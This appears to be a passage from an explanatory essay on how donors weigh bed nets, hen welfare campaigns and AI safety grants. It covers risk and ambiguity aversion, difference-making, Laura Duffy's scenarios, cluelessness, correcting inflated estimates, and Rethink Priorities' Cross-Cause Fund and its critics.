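People who want to avoid the worst outcomes care most about what happens if things go badly. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, illustrates this with a day at the beach worth 2 if the weather is cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot, with probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. The expected value is 4. The visitor is sure of getting 2, has an 80% chance of at least 1 more, and has a 40% chance of another 3. A cautious visitor gives the uncertain gains less weight than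 their probabilities, for instance by squaring the probabilities. The day is then worth 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12.

The second row of the table uses the same squaring and assumes that the catastrophe has a 10% chance, which the grant lowers, on balance, by 1 in 20,000. Squaring makes a small improvement in a 90% chance of safety count 1.8 times as much, while the nets, if they help only when there is no catastrophe, count 0.9 times as much. The grant's lead over the nets therefore doubles. Buchak finds more generally that, among projects with equal expected value, this kind of donor prefers insurance against disaster to a steady gain, and a steady gain to a long shot at a wonderful future.

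This favours AI safety only if extinction is the worst outcome. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that efforts to bring about a long happy future also raise the chance of a long miserable one. A donor who fears a long miserable future most might prefer not to extend the future at all.

Donors who want their own money to make a difference judge a grant by what it changes, and they dislike finding that it did nothing or did harm. Bednets pull ahead of the example grant once harms count 1.8 times as much as benefits, and if harms count double, the grant's value falls to 100,000 − 2 × 50,000 = 0. The grant also has a 99.985% chance of having no effect. Hilary Greaves told 80,000 Hours that someone who wants to be sure of making a difference shouldn't work on preventing extinction, because their contribution has only a minuscule chance of changing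 the outcome.

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that this attitude conflicts with wanting the world to go well. In an example adapted from the paper, a coin flip decides how bad a flood is. Without help, 10 people survive on heads and nobody does on tails. Project A saves 10 more people either way, so 20 survive on heads and 10 on tails. Project B saves nobody on heads and 21 people on tails, so 10 or 21 survive. B is slightly better for the people in danger, but a donor who hates the thought of achieving nothing will choose A.

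The attitude can also lead a group to a bad result. A thousand donors might each refuse to fund AI safety because their own grant probably won't matter, and together pass up a 1 in 10,000 reduction in extinction risk. Greaves and colleagues leave open whether a wish for a meaningful life could justify the attitude. *Better difference-making views* proposes versions that avoid the objections, but some of them could favour long shots even more than expected value does.

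Dislike of unknown probabilities is called ambiguity aversion. Suppose the chance that the grant causes the catastrophe could be anything from zero to 1 in 10,000. Across that range, the grant's expected value falls from 100,000 to zero. A donor who gives 90% of the weight to the lowest value and the rest to the highest values the grant at 10,000, which equals the benchmark. A donor who gives the lowest value more weight than that prefers the nets. A donor who also wants to avoid the worst outcomes has to weigh that wish against the dislike of unknown probabilities.

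### Laura Duffy's twelve scenarios

In 2023, Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities tested how much these attitudes change the ranking of real causes by modelling the effect of spending $100 million on each project. For existential risk, Duffy counted only people living in the next 120 to 180 years and assumed a population and quality of life close to today's. This leaves out the vast future populations that people usually cite when arguing for preventing extinction.

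The table shows Duffy's twelve scenarios for an existential risk project. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. The average reduction allows for projects that fail or backfire, and the last column rescales Duffy's results to $1 million.

| Scenario | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Basis points removed per $1 billion, if good | Average reduction | DALYs averted by $1 million |
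|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.2 | 13,000 |
| 2 | 20% | 55% | 1–10 | 0.3 | 47,000 |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.8 | 88,000 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.5–5 | 1.6 | 188,000 |
| 5 | 90% | 55% | 1–10 | 1.5 | 200,000 |
| 6 | 90% | 90% | 1–10 | 3.2 | 374,000 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 5–15 | 7.2 | 844,000 |
| 8 | 90% | 55% | 5–15 | 3.5 | 422,000 |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 50–150 | 6.9 | 806,000 |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 50–150 | 72 | 8.5 million |
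| 11 | 90% | 90% | 500–1,000 | 567 | 67 million |
| 12 | 20% | 55% | 500–1,000 | 55 | 6.3 million |

Duffy considered scenarios 1 and 2 extremely plausible, 3 to 5 plausible, 6 to 9 possible, and the last three implausible. The donor assumes that $1 billion removes a thousandth of a 10% risk, which is one basis point and falls between scenarios 3 and 5.

For comparison, $1 million for the Against Malaria Foundation averted 19,100 DALYs. The same amount for cage-free campaigns averted 1.13 million with welfare ranges based on Rethink Priorities' work, and 73,000 if a hen's welfare range is only 1% to 4% of a human's. Duffy also modelled two shrimp projects. A hypothetical project to reduce harmful ammonia in shrimp farms averted 1.47 million DALYs with the high welfare ranges and 18,500 with low ones. Stunning shrimp before slaughter averted 38,000 with the high ranges and 500 with the low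 ones.

Judged by expected value alone, an existential risk project would have to reduce that risk by about 1.5 basis points (0.015 percentage points) per $1 billion to do ten times as much good as bed nets. If hens are assigned high welfare ranges, existential risk projects do more good than helping hens only in the implausible scenarios.

Duffy then applied four methods of weighing risk. The first two give a project credit only if it actually prevents a catastrophe. One ranks the possible results of the spending and gives extra weight to the worst, while the other weights bad results by how bad they are. The third values any change in the probability of catastrophe but leans towards pessimistic estimates of that change. The fourth applies Buchak's method for avoiding the worst to eight possible worlds, which differ in whether hens are suffering immensely, whether shrimp are, and whether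 humanity loses its future.

These are approximate multiples of the value of nets under the same attitude, calculated from Duffy's rounded scores. "Harmful" means worse than doing nothing.

| | Expected value | Own difference, by rank | Own difference, by size of harm | Change in risk, strong ambiguity aversion | Avoiding the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hens, high welfare range | 59 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
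| Hens, low welfare range | 4 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Shrimp ammonia, high range | 77 | 16 | 25 | 4 | 25 |
| Scenario 1 | 0.7 | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | 0.1 |
| Scenario 4 | 10 | 0.1 | 2 | 8 | 1.3 |
| Scenario 5 | 10 | Harmful | Harmful | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Scenario 7 | 44 | Harmful | 6 | 40 | 6 |
| Scenario 9 | 42 | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | 6 |

Scenarios 4 and 5 have almost the same expected value, but an effect in scenario 5 has a 45% chance of being harmful, compared with 10% in scenario 4. A donor who is even slightly averse to doing harm would therefore rate scenario 5 as worse than doing nothing. Spending on hens still does better than spending on nets under every attitude in the table, even at the low welfare range.

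In the last column, scenario 7's lead over nets falls from 44 times to 6, which is surprising because Duffy wrote that avoiding the worst raises the value of existential risk work relative to other causes. One possible reason is that the worst worlds in the model also contain immense animal suffering, so extinction isn't the only disaster to avoid. Buchak showed that this attitude can favour AI safety, but it doesn't always do so in Duffy's model.

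A companion study by Duffy also looked at effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years. Over that timescale, a risky existential risk project ranked first on expected value but last under moderate aversion to making no difference. A donor might require at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people before giving up saving 10 for certain, though on expected value anything above 1% is enough. That donor would reject all the existential risk projects in the study. Risk aversion also matters within global health. A campaign for road safety laws with a 24% chance of success roughly matched bed nets on expected value, but lost at least half of its relative value under low to moderate risk aversion.

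Many of the inputs are guesses, and some favour existential risk work. Duffy assumed that every project was good on average and that a backfire never did more harm than success would have done good. Other inputs favour the other causes. The estimate for hens is more than three times the donor's original one, and the study ignores diminishing returns. The signs in the table are therefore more reliable than the exact multiples. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, notes that researchers usually expect effective projects to reduce risk by 0.1 to 10 basis points per $1 billion. Projects with much larger effects can still be worthwhile despite a high chance of backfiring, but that chance matters a great deal for projects with effects in this realistic range.

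### How AI safety money could do harm

People who work on AI safety disagree about how likely it is to backfire. In *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, Schmied (2026) puts the chance that the field has done more good than harm so far at perhaps 60%, with little confidence in the number. The list quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who now works on AI safety, as putting the odds of a positive impact at "worse than 51/49". Karnofsky still considers AI safety a great cause.

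If the possible harms are as large as the benefits, a 60% chance of doing good and a 40% chance of doing harm leave 20% of the value. The donor's 32,000 DALYs fall to 6,400, which is less than the benchmark. At a 51% chance of doing good, they fall to 640. A donor who counts future generations and expects constant risk starts from 800,000 DALYs. Even at 51%, that leaves 16,000, so AI safety stays ahead of nets.

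The main worry is that safety work speeds up AI development. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began partly as safety research and also made chatbots much more useful to customers. Schmied adds that safety funding, training and publicity can draw talented people into building AI, and that the safety movement contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Expert Survey* (2025), one respondent feared that research on predicting new AI abilities could also help people create dangerous ones.

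*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if development goes twice as fast, each generation of AI is available for only half as long to help with safety research, so researchers know less when the next one arrives. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) argues that going slower also adds some danger, because each extra month that a given level of AI is in use brings more chances for misuse. The danger from each new step in ability stays the same.

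The amount of acceleration that would cancel out a grant's benefit depends on how much delay reduces risk. Suppose each year of delay lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. A $1 million grant that directly lowers the risk by 1 in 10 million does more harm than good if it brings powerful AI forward by more than about five minutes. For a $1 billion grant with the same effect per dollar, the threshold is under four days.

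That limit sounds easy to exceed, and the early history of the AI companies suggests the field may once have exceeded it. But companies now have enough commercial reasons to build powerful AI that another safety grant probably does little to speed them up. Critics who blame the safety movement for these companies should also credit it with whatever safety work the companies do. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* accepts that recruiting and training people could do harm, but expects it to be very positive on average when thoughtful, well-informed people run it.

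*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* recommends moving money towards lobbying and policy, so that governments make companies use what researchers discover. But policy can also backfire, and Schmied mentions badly designed rules, conflict between great powers, and political polarisation. Rules that concentrate control of AI could help authoritarian governments, while rules that spread control could make misuse easier. Even alignment research influences policy, because it affects how solvable the problem looks, and weak research can give companies and governments a false sense of security.

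A donor can avoid some of this harm by asking whether an AI company would pay for the result to improve its products. If so, the grant is more likely to speed up AI, and someone else would probably have funded the work anyway.

### Unknown long-run effects of nets and cage-free campaigns

Only the near-term effects of bednets are well understood, so they may be less safe than they look to a donor who fears doing harm. The 200 children saved by $1 million of nets will grow up, have families, work, vote and use resources. Their descendants might include scientists who prevent a pandemic or people who start a war. Counting only people alive today, a change of 1 in 32 million in the probability of extinction matters as much as all the direct effects of those nets. Nobody knows whether saving 200 lives changes the probability by that much, or in which direction.

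Some indirect effects are easier to estimate, but even these can change sign. A commenter on Duffy's study calculated that the suffering of farmed animals reduces the value of GiveWell's top charities by about 9% at current levels of meat consumption. The commenter also estimated that farmed animals' suffering worldwide is 4.64 times as large as all human happiness. On that estimate, saving a life in a poor country would do more harm than good if people there came to eat like the average person worldwide. The indirect effects of cage-free campaigns are also unclear, since they may teach people to care about animals or make them comfortable eating eggs for another century.

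Philosophers call it cluelessness when someone can't say, even on balance, whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad. A clueless donor has many specific reasons on both sides and no sensible way to weigh them. She therefore can't assume that the unknown effects cancel out in the calculation, as they would with a coin toss, where there is no more reason to expect one side than the other.

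Anthony DiGiovanni argued in a comment on Schmied's list that the effects people can think of are a tiny and biased sample of all the effects an action has, so a favourable balance among them is weak evidence about the total. Schmied is more willing to extrapolate from what people know. If DiGiovanni is right, the problem applies to bed nets, hen welfare and AI safety, so a donor can't use it against AI safety alone.

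A donor could respond by counting only foreseeable effects. That favours bed nets and hen welfare work, whose foreseeable benefits are large and come fairly soon. But ignoring the other effects doesn't show that they are small. One argument for AI safety is that people who try to lower a risk should succeed more often than they accidentally raise it, though the many ways their work can backfire weaken this argument.

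### Why the highest estimates are usually too high

Suppose ten projects each avert 10,000 DALYs, but the donor sees only estimates with random errors. The highest estimate will almost always be too high. If the estimates are typically off by a factor of two, the best-looking project will appear to avert about 29,000 DALYs. If they are typically off by a factor of ten, it will appear to avert about 350,000. A donor who always picks the project with the highest estimate will, on average, achieve less than expected, and the shortfall will be largest where the evidence is weakest.

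The usual correction is the weighted average used for hens earlier, which marks an estimate down more when the evidence is weaker. If true values and errors are both spread evenly around their middle on a logarithmic scale, the formula is:

corrected value = expected value beforehand × (estimate ÷ expected value beforehand)^w

w = a² ÷ (a² + b²)

Here "expected value beforehand" is the donor's middle guess, a is how widely projects' true values vary, and b is the size of the errors. Rethink Priorities has used similar reasoning to show why estimates of effects further in the future should get less weight.

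In this table, the donor's middle guess is 10,000 DALYs per $1 million, and the true values of projects typically differ from it by a factor of ten. The error sizes are illustrative.

| $1 million for | Estimate, DALYs | Typical error | Corrected, DALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A | 14,500 | 1.5 times | 14,300 |
| Hens, median welfare range | 332,000 | 10 times | 58,000 |
| AI safety, people alive today | 32,000 | 100 times | 13,000 |
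| AI safety, all future people, if the risk falls to 0.01% | 800 million | 1,000 times | 31,000 |

The estimate based on future generations starts at 80,000 times the benchmark and ends at about three times, below the estimate for hens. The vitamin A estimate hardly changes, because large trials leave less room for error.

The size of the correction depends heavily on how much the donor thinks projects' true values vary. If they typically vary by a factor of 1,000 instead of ten, the last estimate falls only to 2.8 million DALYs. The donor can't work out the right factor from past health grants, since none tried to save all future generations. The corrected figures are also middle estimates, so a small chance of a far larger result would raise the expected value above them, most of all for AI safety.

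## Dividing money between worldviews that disagree

Bednets, hen campaigns and AI safety can each be the best use of the money, depending on what the donor assumes about animals, future people and risk. A donor who finds more than one set of assumptions plausible can give the whole $1 million to the cause favored by the set they believe most, or divide it between causes.

### Coefficient Giving's case for dividing

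Coefficient Giving's current statement on the subject, *Worldview Diversification*, draws on an article the funder published in 2016 and describes four worldviews. One favours measurable gains in wellbeing, often for the world's poorest people. Another, which covers AI safety, favours preventing unlikely but enormous disasters. A third favours scientific and technological progress, and a fourth extends moral concern to animals. Coefficient Giving finds all four plausible and none clearly better than the rest, so it divides its money among them.

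Coefficient Giving finds most compelling the argument that these worldviews have no shared scale. One person may weigh human and animal suffering equally, while another sees something distinctively bad in human suffering. They disagree about what kind of thing matters, as well as how much. Coefficient Giving doubts that any common unit, such as the value of saving a life today, could settle this. It therefore divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, and accepts that it won't do the most good possible by any single standard.

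That directly challenges the donor's method, because converting everything into DALYs assumes the kind of scale that Coefficient Giving doubts. But a funder can't avoid comparing, because if it gives its next million to hens instead of nets, it has treated the hens as worth at least as much, even if it never wrote down a number. Coefficient Giving calls its position controversial and doesn't claim it is obviously correct.

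Its other arguments work even if there is a shared scale. The simplest is diminishing returns. Suppose a funder thinks the next dollar for AI safety does three times as much good as the next one for nets. If returns fall in proportion to spending, nets become the better choice once the AI budget has tripled. A funder with a billion dollars could triple that budget by itself.

Working in several areas also makes it easier for a funder to change its priorities. Coefficient Giving says its views have changed a lot over the past decade, and a funder that already has staff and contacts in a field can expand there quickly. Funders can also apply lessons from one area to another, for example from global health to preventing pandemics, and colleagues with different starting assumptions notice one another's blind spots. These are good reasons to keep a small team in each area, but not to give every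 area hundreds of millions of dollars.

Dividing the money also limits the damage from mistakes. The highest estimate may be the product of several bad guesses, and the larger those guesses make it, the more money a donor who follows it will misdirect. If each worldview gets a share that reflects its credibility, the donor wastes only the share given to a worldview that never deserved support. The same rule limits the benefit when a worldview with a small share turns out to be right.

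### The case against, and why smaller donors may concentrate

Coefficient Giving also explains the case against its own policy. Investors spread their money because they don't know which stock will do best and could be ruined if they guess wrong, but a philanthropist can't go bankrupt in the same way. A funder that wants to help others as much as possible should therefore take bigger risks than an investor would, which favours backing its best guess. Coefficient Giving replies that it doesn't have a best guess it can defend on neutral grounds, and says it might choose differently if one worldview came to look overwhelmingly better.

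The argument from diminishing returns doesn't always justify much division either. If a funder's worldview makes AI safety look 1,000 times better than any other area, the returns to AI safety would have to fall by a factor of 1,000 before a second area deserved any money.

Dividing money by how credible each worldview is also requires guesses. Nobody has a neutral way to decide whether concern for animals deserves 10% of the money or 40%, and someone has to choose which worldviews to include. Adding one that gives great weight to insects or digital minds leaves less money for all the others.

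Coefficient Giving thinks focusing on one area can make sense for smaller donors or those with strong convictions. A donor's size matters because $1 million hardly changes the returns in a field where one funder expects to commit over $1 billion this year. A donor who gives $1,000 also gains little from preserving the option to work in three fields, since they have no staff to move from one to another.

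The argument about shared scales is harder to dismiss for small donors. Someone giving $1,000 can be as unsure how much hens matter as someone giving $1 billion. If uncertainty about values is the best reason to divide money between worldviews, it seems to apply to both donors.

A small donor can treat all donors' money as one pool and give to whichever cause moves the pool closest to the split they want. Suppose they want 40% to go to global health, 30% to animal welfare and 30% to AI safety, but other donors give 60%, 5% and 35%. They should then give everything to animal welfare. By this reasoning, the donor gives to a single cause because they are uncertain, and that cause may not be the one they believe in most. The result also depends on whose money counts as part of the pool. Global health dominates if the pool includes all foreign aid, but its share is much smaller if only effective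 altruist funders count.

### One budget, three methods

Donors who do want to divide their money have several ways to do it. In this example, the donor is 40% confident in a worldview that counts only people alive today, 30% confident in one that focuses on animals, and 30% confident in one that focuses on future generations. Philosophers call these levels of confidence credences. The scores are in thousands of DALYs averted per $1 million:

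| Worldview | Credence | Global health | Animal welfare | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 40% | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Animals | 30% | 0 | 330 | 0 |
| Future generations | 30% | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |

The 10 is the bednet benchmark, the 5 is roughly the AI safety estimate after the sixfold rise in funding, and the 330 is the hen estimate at the median welfare range. The 100,000 stands for 100 million DALYs, which lies between the estimates for a risk that falls to 1% per century and one that falls to 0.01%. The zeros keep the example simple, and we assume that returns don't fall as funding increases.

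To maximise expected value, the donor multiplies each score by the credence and adds up the columns. Global health gets 0.4 × 10 = 4, animal welfare gets 0.3 × 330 = 99, and AI safety gets 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 100,000 = 30,002. All the money goes to AI safety, even though the donor is 70% confident in worldviews that would put it elsewhere. With diminishing returns, all the money would still go to AI safety until its returns had fallen by a factor of about 300.

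A donor who splits the budget by credence gives each worldview a share equal to its credence and spends that share on the cause that scores highest under that worldview, so global health gets 40%, animals 30% and AI safety 30%. The size of the scores doesn't affect the split, which would be the same if the donor changed 100,000 to 100 or to 10³⁰.

Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, treats the worldviews as if each had a representative at a negotiation. The method picks the division that makes this product as large as possible:

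(10g + 5a)^0.4 × (330w)^0.3 × (100,000a)^0.3

Here g, w and a are the shares for global health, animal welfare and AI safety. Each bracket is the value of the division according to one worldview, where funding nothing has a value of zero. The exponents are the credences.

The best division is 10% for global health, 30% for animals and 60% for AI safety. Moving one percentage point from global health to AI safety, starting from the 40/30/30 split, lowers the score for people alive today from 5.5 to 5.45, a loss of about 0.9%, and raises the score for future generations by 3.3%. Weighted by the credences, the gain is almost three times the loss, so the product grows. Each further move increases the product by less, until the weighted gain and loss are equal at 10% for global health and 60% for AI safety.

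Only percentage changes matter in Nash bargaining, so the size of the 100,000 figure makes no difference, just as in the credence split. AI safety gets more than it does in the credence split because two of the worldviews value it. If people alive today gained nothing from AI safety, Nash bargaining would give the same 40/30/30 as the credence split.

| Method | Global health | Animal welfare | AI safety |
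|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising expected value | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Splitting by credence | $400,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Nash bargaining from zero | $100,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |

Oddly, bargaining leaves the worldview with the most credence with a score of 4, compared with 5.5 under the credence split, because spending on AI safety also scores fairly well under that worldview. If its score for AI safety were 6 instead of 5, global health would get nothing, and if it were 2, global health would get 32.5%. Changing this very uncertain estimate by a few points can therefore move about a third of the budget.

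The result also depends on what happens if the negotiation fails. Suppose each worldview would then spend its own share under the credence split. In this example, any other division would leave at least one worldview worse off, and that worldview would reject it, so the result goes back to 40/30/30.

Bargaining has an advantage over splitting when a good compromise exists. For example, under each of two equally credible worldviews, the best project might score 10, the other worldview's best project 0 and a third project 9. Splitting the money equally between the two best projects scores 5 under each worldview. Nash bargaining puts everything into the third project, which scores 9 under both.

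The choice of method depends largely on whether the donor trusts the shared scale. If 100 million DALYs for future generations really are 10,000 times as good as the 10,000 DALYs from bednets, a donor needs a reason to give up the first to protect the second. If the worldviews' scores measure different things, adding them makes little sense, and the other two methods fit better.

### How the Cross-Cause Fund does it

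Rethink Priorities applied several methods at once when it launched its Cross-Cause Fund in May 2026. The fund pools donations and passes them on to eight existing funds. GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Lead Exposure Action Fund work on global health. The EA Animal Welfare Fund and two funds run by the Navigation Fund work on animals. The others are Longview Philanthropy's funds for AI and nuclear weapons policy, and Sentinel Bio, which works to prevent pandemics.

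The researchers estimate what the next dollar given to each fund achieves, in units that suit its work, such as years of life saved or years of chicken suffering avoided. They also estimate how quickly the returns fall. They put the results for each fund into a grid of six time periods and eight risk profiles. Each risk profile is a different way of turning a range of possible outcomes into one number.

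The model then scores every fund under each of 14 worldviews, applying moral weights as well as the period weights and AI discount described earlier. In one example, Rethink Priorities scores GiveWell's fund with slightly lower weights for later periods. Life-years saved contribute about 12,900 points, mostly from the first five years, and less disability and higher incomes bring the total to about 20,000.

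Risk profiles can change the scores far more than this. One profile distrusts the best outcomes. It counts everything up to the 97.5th percentile in full, gives an outcome at the 99th percentile only 1% of its normal weight, and ignores anything above the 99.9th. These scores are for a worldview that cares about people, including those in the far future, but gives no weight to animals:

| Fund | Plain expected value | Distrusting the best outcomes |
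|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

Without the best outcomes, GiveWell's score barely changes, because its results don't depend on rare successes. The scores of all three catastrophe funds turn negative, and the AI fund's is by far the most negative, at about 25 times the size of its original score. That implies the best few per cent of simulations add roughly 2.8 × 10³¹ points to the AI fund's score, while the rest subtract about 2.7 × 10³¹. In this model, possible harm cancels about 96% of the AI fund's potential benefit, compared with less than 5% for Sentinel Bio. A donor who accepts these inputs has a strong reason to prefer preventing pandemics.

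Each aggregation method then divides an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million. After each step, the model lowers the returns of the funds that received money, so a different fund may come out ahead in the next step. The May version used nine methods, including Nash bargaining. Rethink Priorities also gave each method a credence, and the final allocation is the average of the nine results, weighted by those credences.

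In a simpler case, a donor with $10 million is 80% confident in the profile that discounts the best outcomes and 20% confident in plain expected value. Splitting the money by credence gives $8 million to GiveWell and $2 million to Sentinel Bio. Maximising expected value across both views (the model's "maximising expected choiceworthiness" method) gives all $10 million to Sentinel Bio, because its score under plain expected value is large enough to outweigh that view's lower credence.

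The less credible view doesn't determine the result at every credence, though, because Sentinel Bio's score under the other view is also enormous, but negative. By the table's figures, GiveWell would rank first once the donor's credence in plain expected value fell below about 4.4%. The AI fund would already score far below zero at 20%.

In another Rethink Priorities example, a donor with $100 million has 45% credence in a worldview focused on the far future, 40% in one that values animals and 15% in a cautious one focused on people. Under the credence split, 40% goes to the animal funds, 27% to Sentinel Bio, 18% to nuclear policy and 15% to GiveWell. The shares for animals and GiveWell equal the donor's credences in the corresponding worldviews. With a method like this, the donor's opinions set each worldview's share, and cost-effectiveness research helps choose funds within it.

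### What has changed since May

By November 2026, Rethink Priorities had changed several parts of the model:

| | May 2026 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation methods | Nine | Six |
| AI's effect on other work | One discount for all work outside AI | A separate multiplier for each fund, which can be above 1, with extinction handled separately |
| Effects in later periods | One weight per period | One factor for effects that fade, another for not knowing whether they are good or bad |
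| Animals | One moral weight per species | A probability that the species matters at all, and a weight if it does |
| Human lives | Life-years saved | Life-years saved, and separately those of people born later |

Most of these changes separate beliefs that the May version had combined. In May, a donor who didn't consider it a loss if future people were never born had to give distant periods a low weight, and the model represented cluelessness the same way. Laura Duffy had called this a weakness. The donor can now leave out people born later while still counting effects on everyone else.

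The new multipliers account for the possibility that AI makes some work more effective, for example by speeding up research. Rethink Priorities still has to guess these numbers, and there are now more of them.

The team remains unsure how to combine worldviews and argues that no single method deserves more than half of anyone's confidence. It commissioned a report on the problem from Harry Lloyd, a philosopher who works on moral uncertainty. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* says the team prioritizes bargaining methods because they stop one extreme view from taking over the budget.

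### Where the money goes

The fund publishes its current split on its home page and revises it as the model changes. In May, one commenter on the launch announcement said that 46% of the fund went to animal welfare, and another said that 13% went to the EA Animal Welfare Fund. A later commenter said that the share for animal welfare was 2.5 times the share for human welfare, and that "AI risk" got a third of the fund, twice the share for public health.

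Together, these comments imply roughly 46% for animals, 18% for global health and 36% for catastrophic risks. The last commenter's "AI risk" probably includes pandemics and nuclear war, since the shares would otherwise leave almost nothing for those two areas. AI safety alone would then get less than a third. The fund's home page, Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, says the team is less confident in how it divides money among the catastrophe funds, because that split depends on how much of the total extinction risk comes from each source.

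Webster reported in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round of grants distributed more than $700,000 according to the recommended split. The animal funds' 46% share would have been about $320,000.

That is far less than the $200 million the model assumes. Rethink Priorities says it treats each gift as part of a "megadonor" because the right split depends on the total amount coming in. This makes sense if the fund eventually grows to that size, or if its donors want to act as part of a larger group. Otherwise it gives up some expected value, since $700,000 is less than one of the model's $2 million steps and wouldn't exhaust the best fund's opportunities. Recommended grants could also be several times a recipient fund's current budget, so Rethink Priorities may hold some money back until the recipient can use it well.

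### Why animals get so much, and AI doesn't get everything

Rethink Priorities gives three reasons for the large animal share. Most of the beings that can plausibly suffer are animals, some of the work helps very large numbers of them cheaply, and its effects are easier to observe than a fall in the risk of extinction. In Duffy's earlier study, hen campaigns beat nets under every attitude to risk in the table above, so they can suit both cautious and bold worldviews that give weight to animals.

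The animal share doesn't grow further partly because some worldviews give great weight to future people and others give animals very little or no weight. The animal funds also can't spend as much money effectively as the global health funds can, so at some point the next $2 million does more good elsewhere.

AI safety faces different limits. Under a worldview that maximises expected value and counts the far future, Sentinel Bio or the nuclear fund may still be the better choice, as in the table of scores. Under a worldview averse to doing harm, the AI fund may be unacceptable. Duffy gave the example of a very risk-averse donor who gives effects more than 500 years away a weight of only 1%. Even that weight can count against a catastrophe fund if the fund has a high enough chance of raising the risk of extinction. Rethink Priorities adds that much AI work is speculative and that people and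 animals are suffering now, whatever happens in ten years.

These reasons explain the model's split but don't show that it is right. A donor who is confident in one set of answers about animals, risk and the future has little reason to compromise with worldviews they reject, and Rethink Priorities says the fund may not suit such donors. It offers them the Donor Compass instead, a quiz with four main questions that uses the same model to produce a personal allocation. An advanced mode lets users change every input and choose the aggregation method. Anyone giving more than $500,000, including the donor with $1 million, can ask the fund to follow a Donor Compass allocation.

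### What critics say

The simplest objection is that the result feels wrong. The commenter who gave the 2.5 figure couldn't accept spending so much more on animals than on people, or putting a third of the fund into something as uncertain as AI risk. Rethink Priorities argues that we can know from common sense that poverty is bad, but not how much money to move from malaria to pandemics, and that an instinct to put humans first may be a bias. That is a fair reply to someone who has only an instinct, but it is less convincing as a defence of the 46%, because that number depends heavily on the team's own judgements about credences.

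Nick Laing, another commenter, worried about who had made these judgements. Laing asked Claude, an AI assistant, to rank the research team's interests and concluded that half the team had been strong advocates for animals, while none seemed to have a special interest in global health. The team's model involves perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions, and Laing compared the problem to economics, where Milton Friedman and Joseph Stiglitz both did excellent work but often reached opposite conclusions. Laing also pointed out that Rethink Priorities' chief executive, Marcus Davis, used to help manage the EA Animal Welfare Fund, which receives some of the money.

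Davis replied that no organisation in effective altruism, including Rethink Priorities, is unbiased on this question, and that Rethink Priorities publishes its assumptions for this reason. According to Davis, the researchers on Laing's list weren't the main contributors. Carmen van Schoubroeck, who led the project, began in global health research, and Davis had started a global health charity. Davis also thought counting backgrounds was a poor test, since GiveWell may employ many malaria specialists because malaria is important. Davis had heard some people focused on catastrophic risks complain that Rethink Priorities is too friendly to animals, and some animal advocates complain that it is too friendly to global health and to work on catastrophic risks.

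Laing had taken the names from a page about the organisation's Worldview Investigations Team. Rethink Priorities says elsewhere that the fund's project team comes mostly from that team and one other, so the page was a reasonable source, though incomplete. Davis asked critics to identify specific inputs that favour one area. That would be more useful than counting backgrounds, but it takes a lot of work and could easily miss a small bias spread across many judgements. A rival model built by people with different interests would be a better check. Davis and Laing both want one, but neither knows of any.

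Vasco Grilo criticizes the quiz's options for jumping from animals not mattering at all to a shrimp counting for 0.1% of a human. Grilo says that several people who have thought about this, including the philosopher William MacAskill, hold views in between. Rethink Priorities agreed that more low options could be valuable, but said it had simplified the quiz after feedback from early testers, and suggested the advanced mode. The gap affects quiz users more than donors to the fund, because the fund's 14 worldviews cover a wider range of weights.

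The advanced mode may not help many of them, though. A later commenter liked the Donor Compass but found it hard to use. They couldn't tell what an answer of 20% or 50% meant in some questions, or how their answers had led to the result. They described the advanced mode as a raw spreadsheet with unexplained technical terms. A donor who misunderstands a question may get a precise allocation for a worldview they don't hold.

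Many of the other inputs are also guesses, including the credences, the shares of extinction risk due to AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and the cut-off at the 97.5th percentile. The hen estimates rest partly on another rough guess, the 70% cut for falling returns. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that reasonable changes to some of these could shift the allocation meaningfully. The model also leaves out indirect effects, simplifies non-utilitarian theories, and excludes virtue ethics entirely. One commenter thought the 60% credence given to consequentialism in the spreadsheet of default inputs was far too high.

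Rethink Priorities' main defence is that people who rely on intuition make the same guesses without writing them down. It also says that with hundreds of millions of dollars to allocate, even a 0.001% improvement could justify spending $1 million on modelling. The arithmetic is wrong, since 0.001% of $200 million is $2,000. Justifying $1 million would take a 0.5% improvement, which still seems achievable when causes may differ in effectiveness by a factor of ten or more.

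A sensitivity analysis would show how much the allocation changes when each guess changes. Duffy said in May that a detailed one would come out soon, but Rethink Priorities was still preparing it in November. Davis had said informally that more than doubling the AI discount barely changes the share for AI. The team hasn't published similar results for the inputs that seem most likely to matter, such as the credence in worldviews that value animals or the amount of harm that AI safety work might do. Until it does, a donor can change those inputs one at a time in the advanced mode and see whether the split still looks acceptable.

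## Why funders reach different answers

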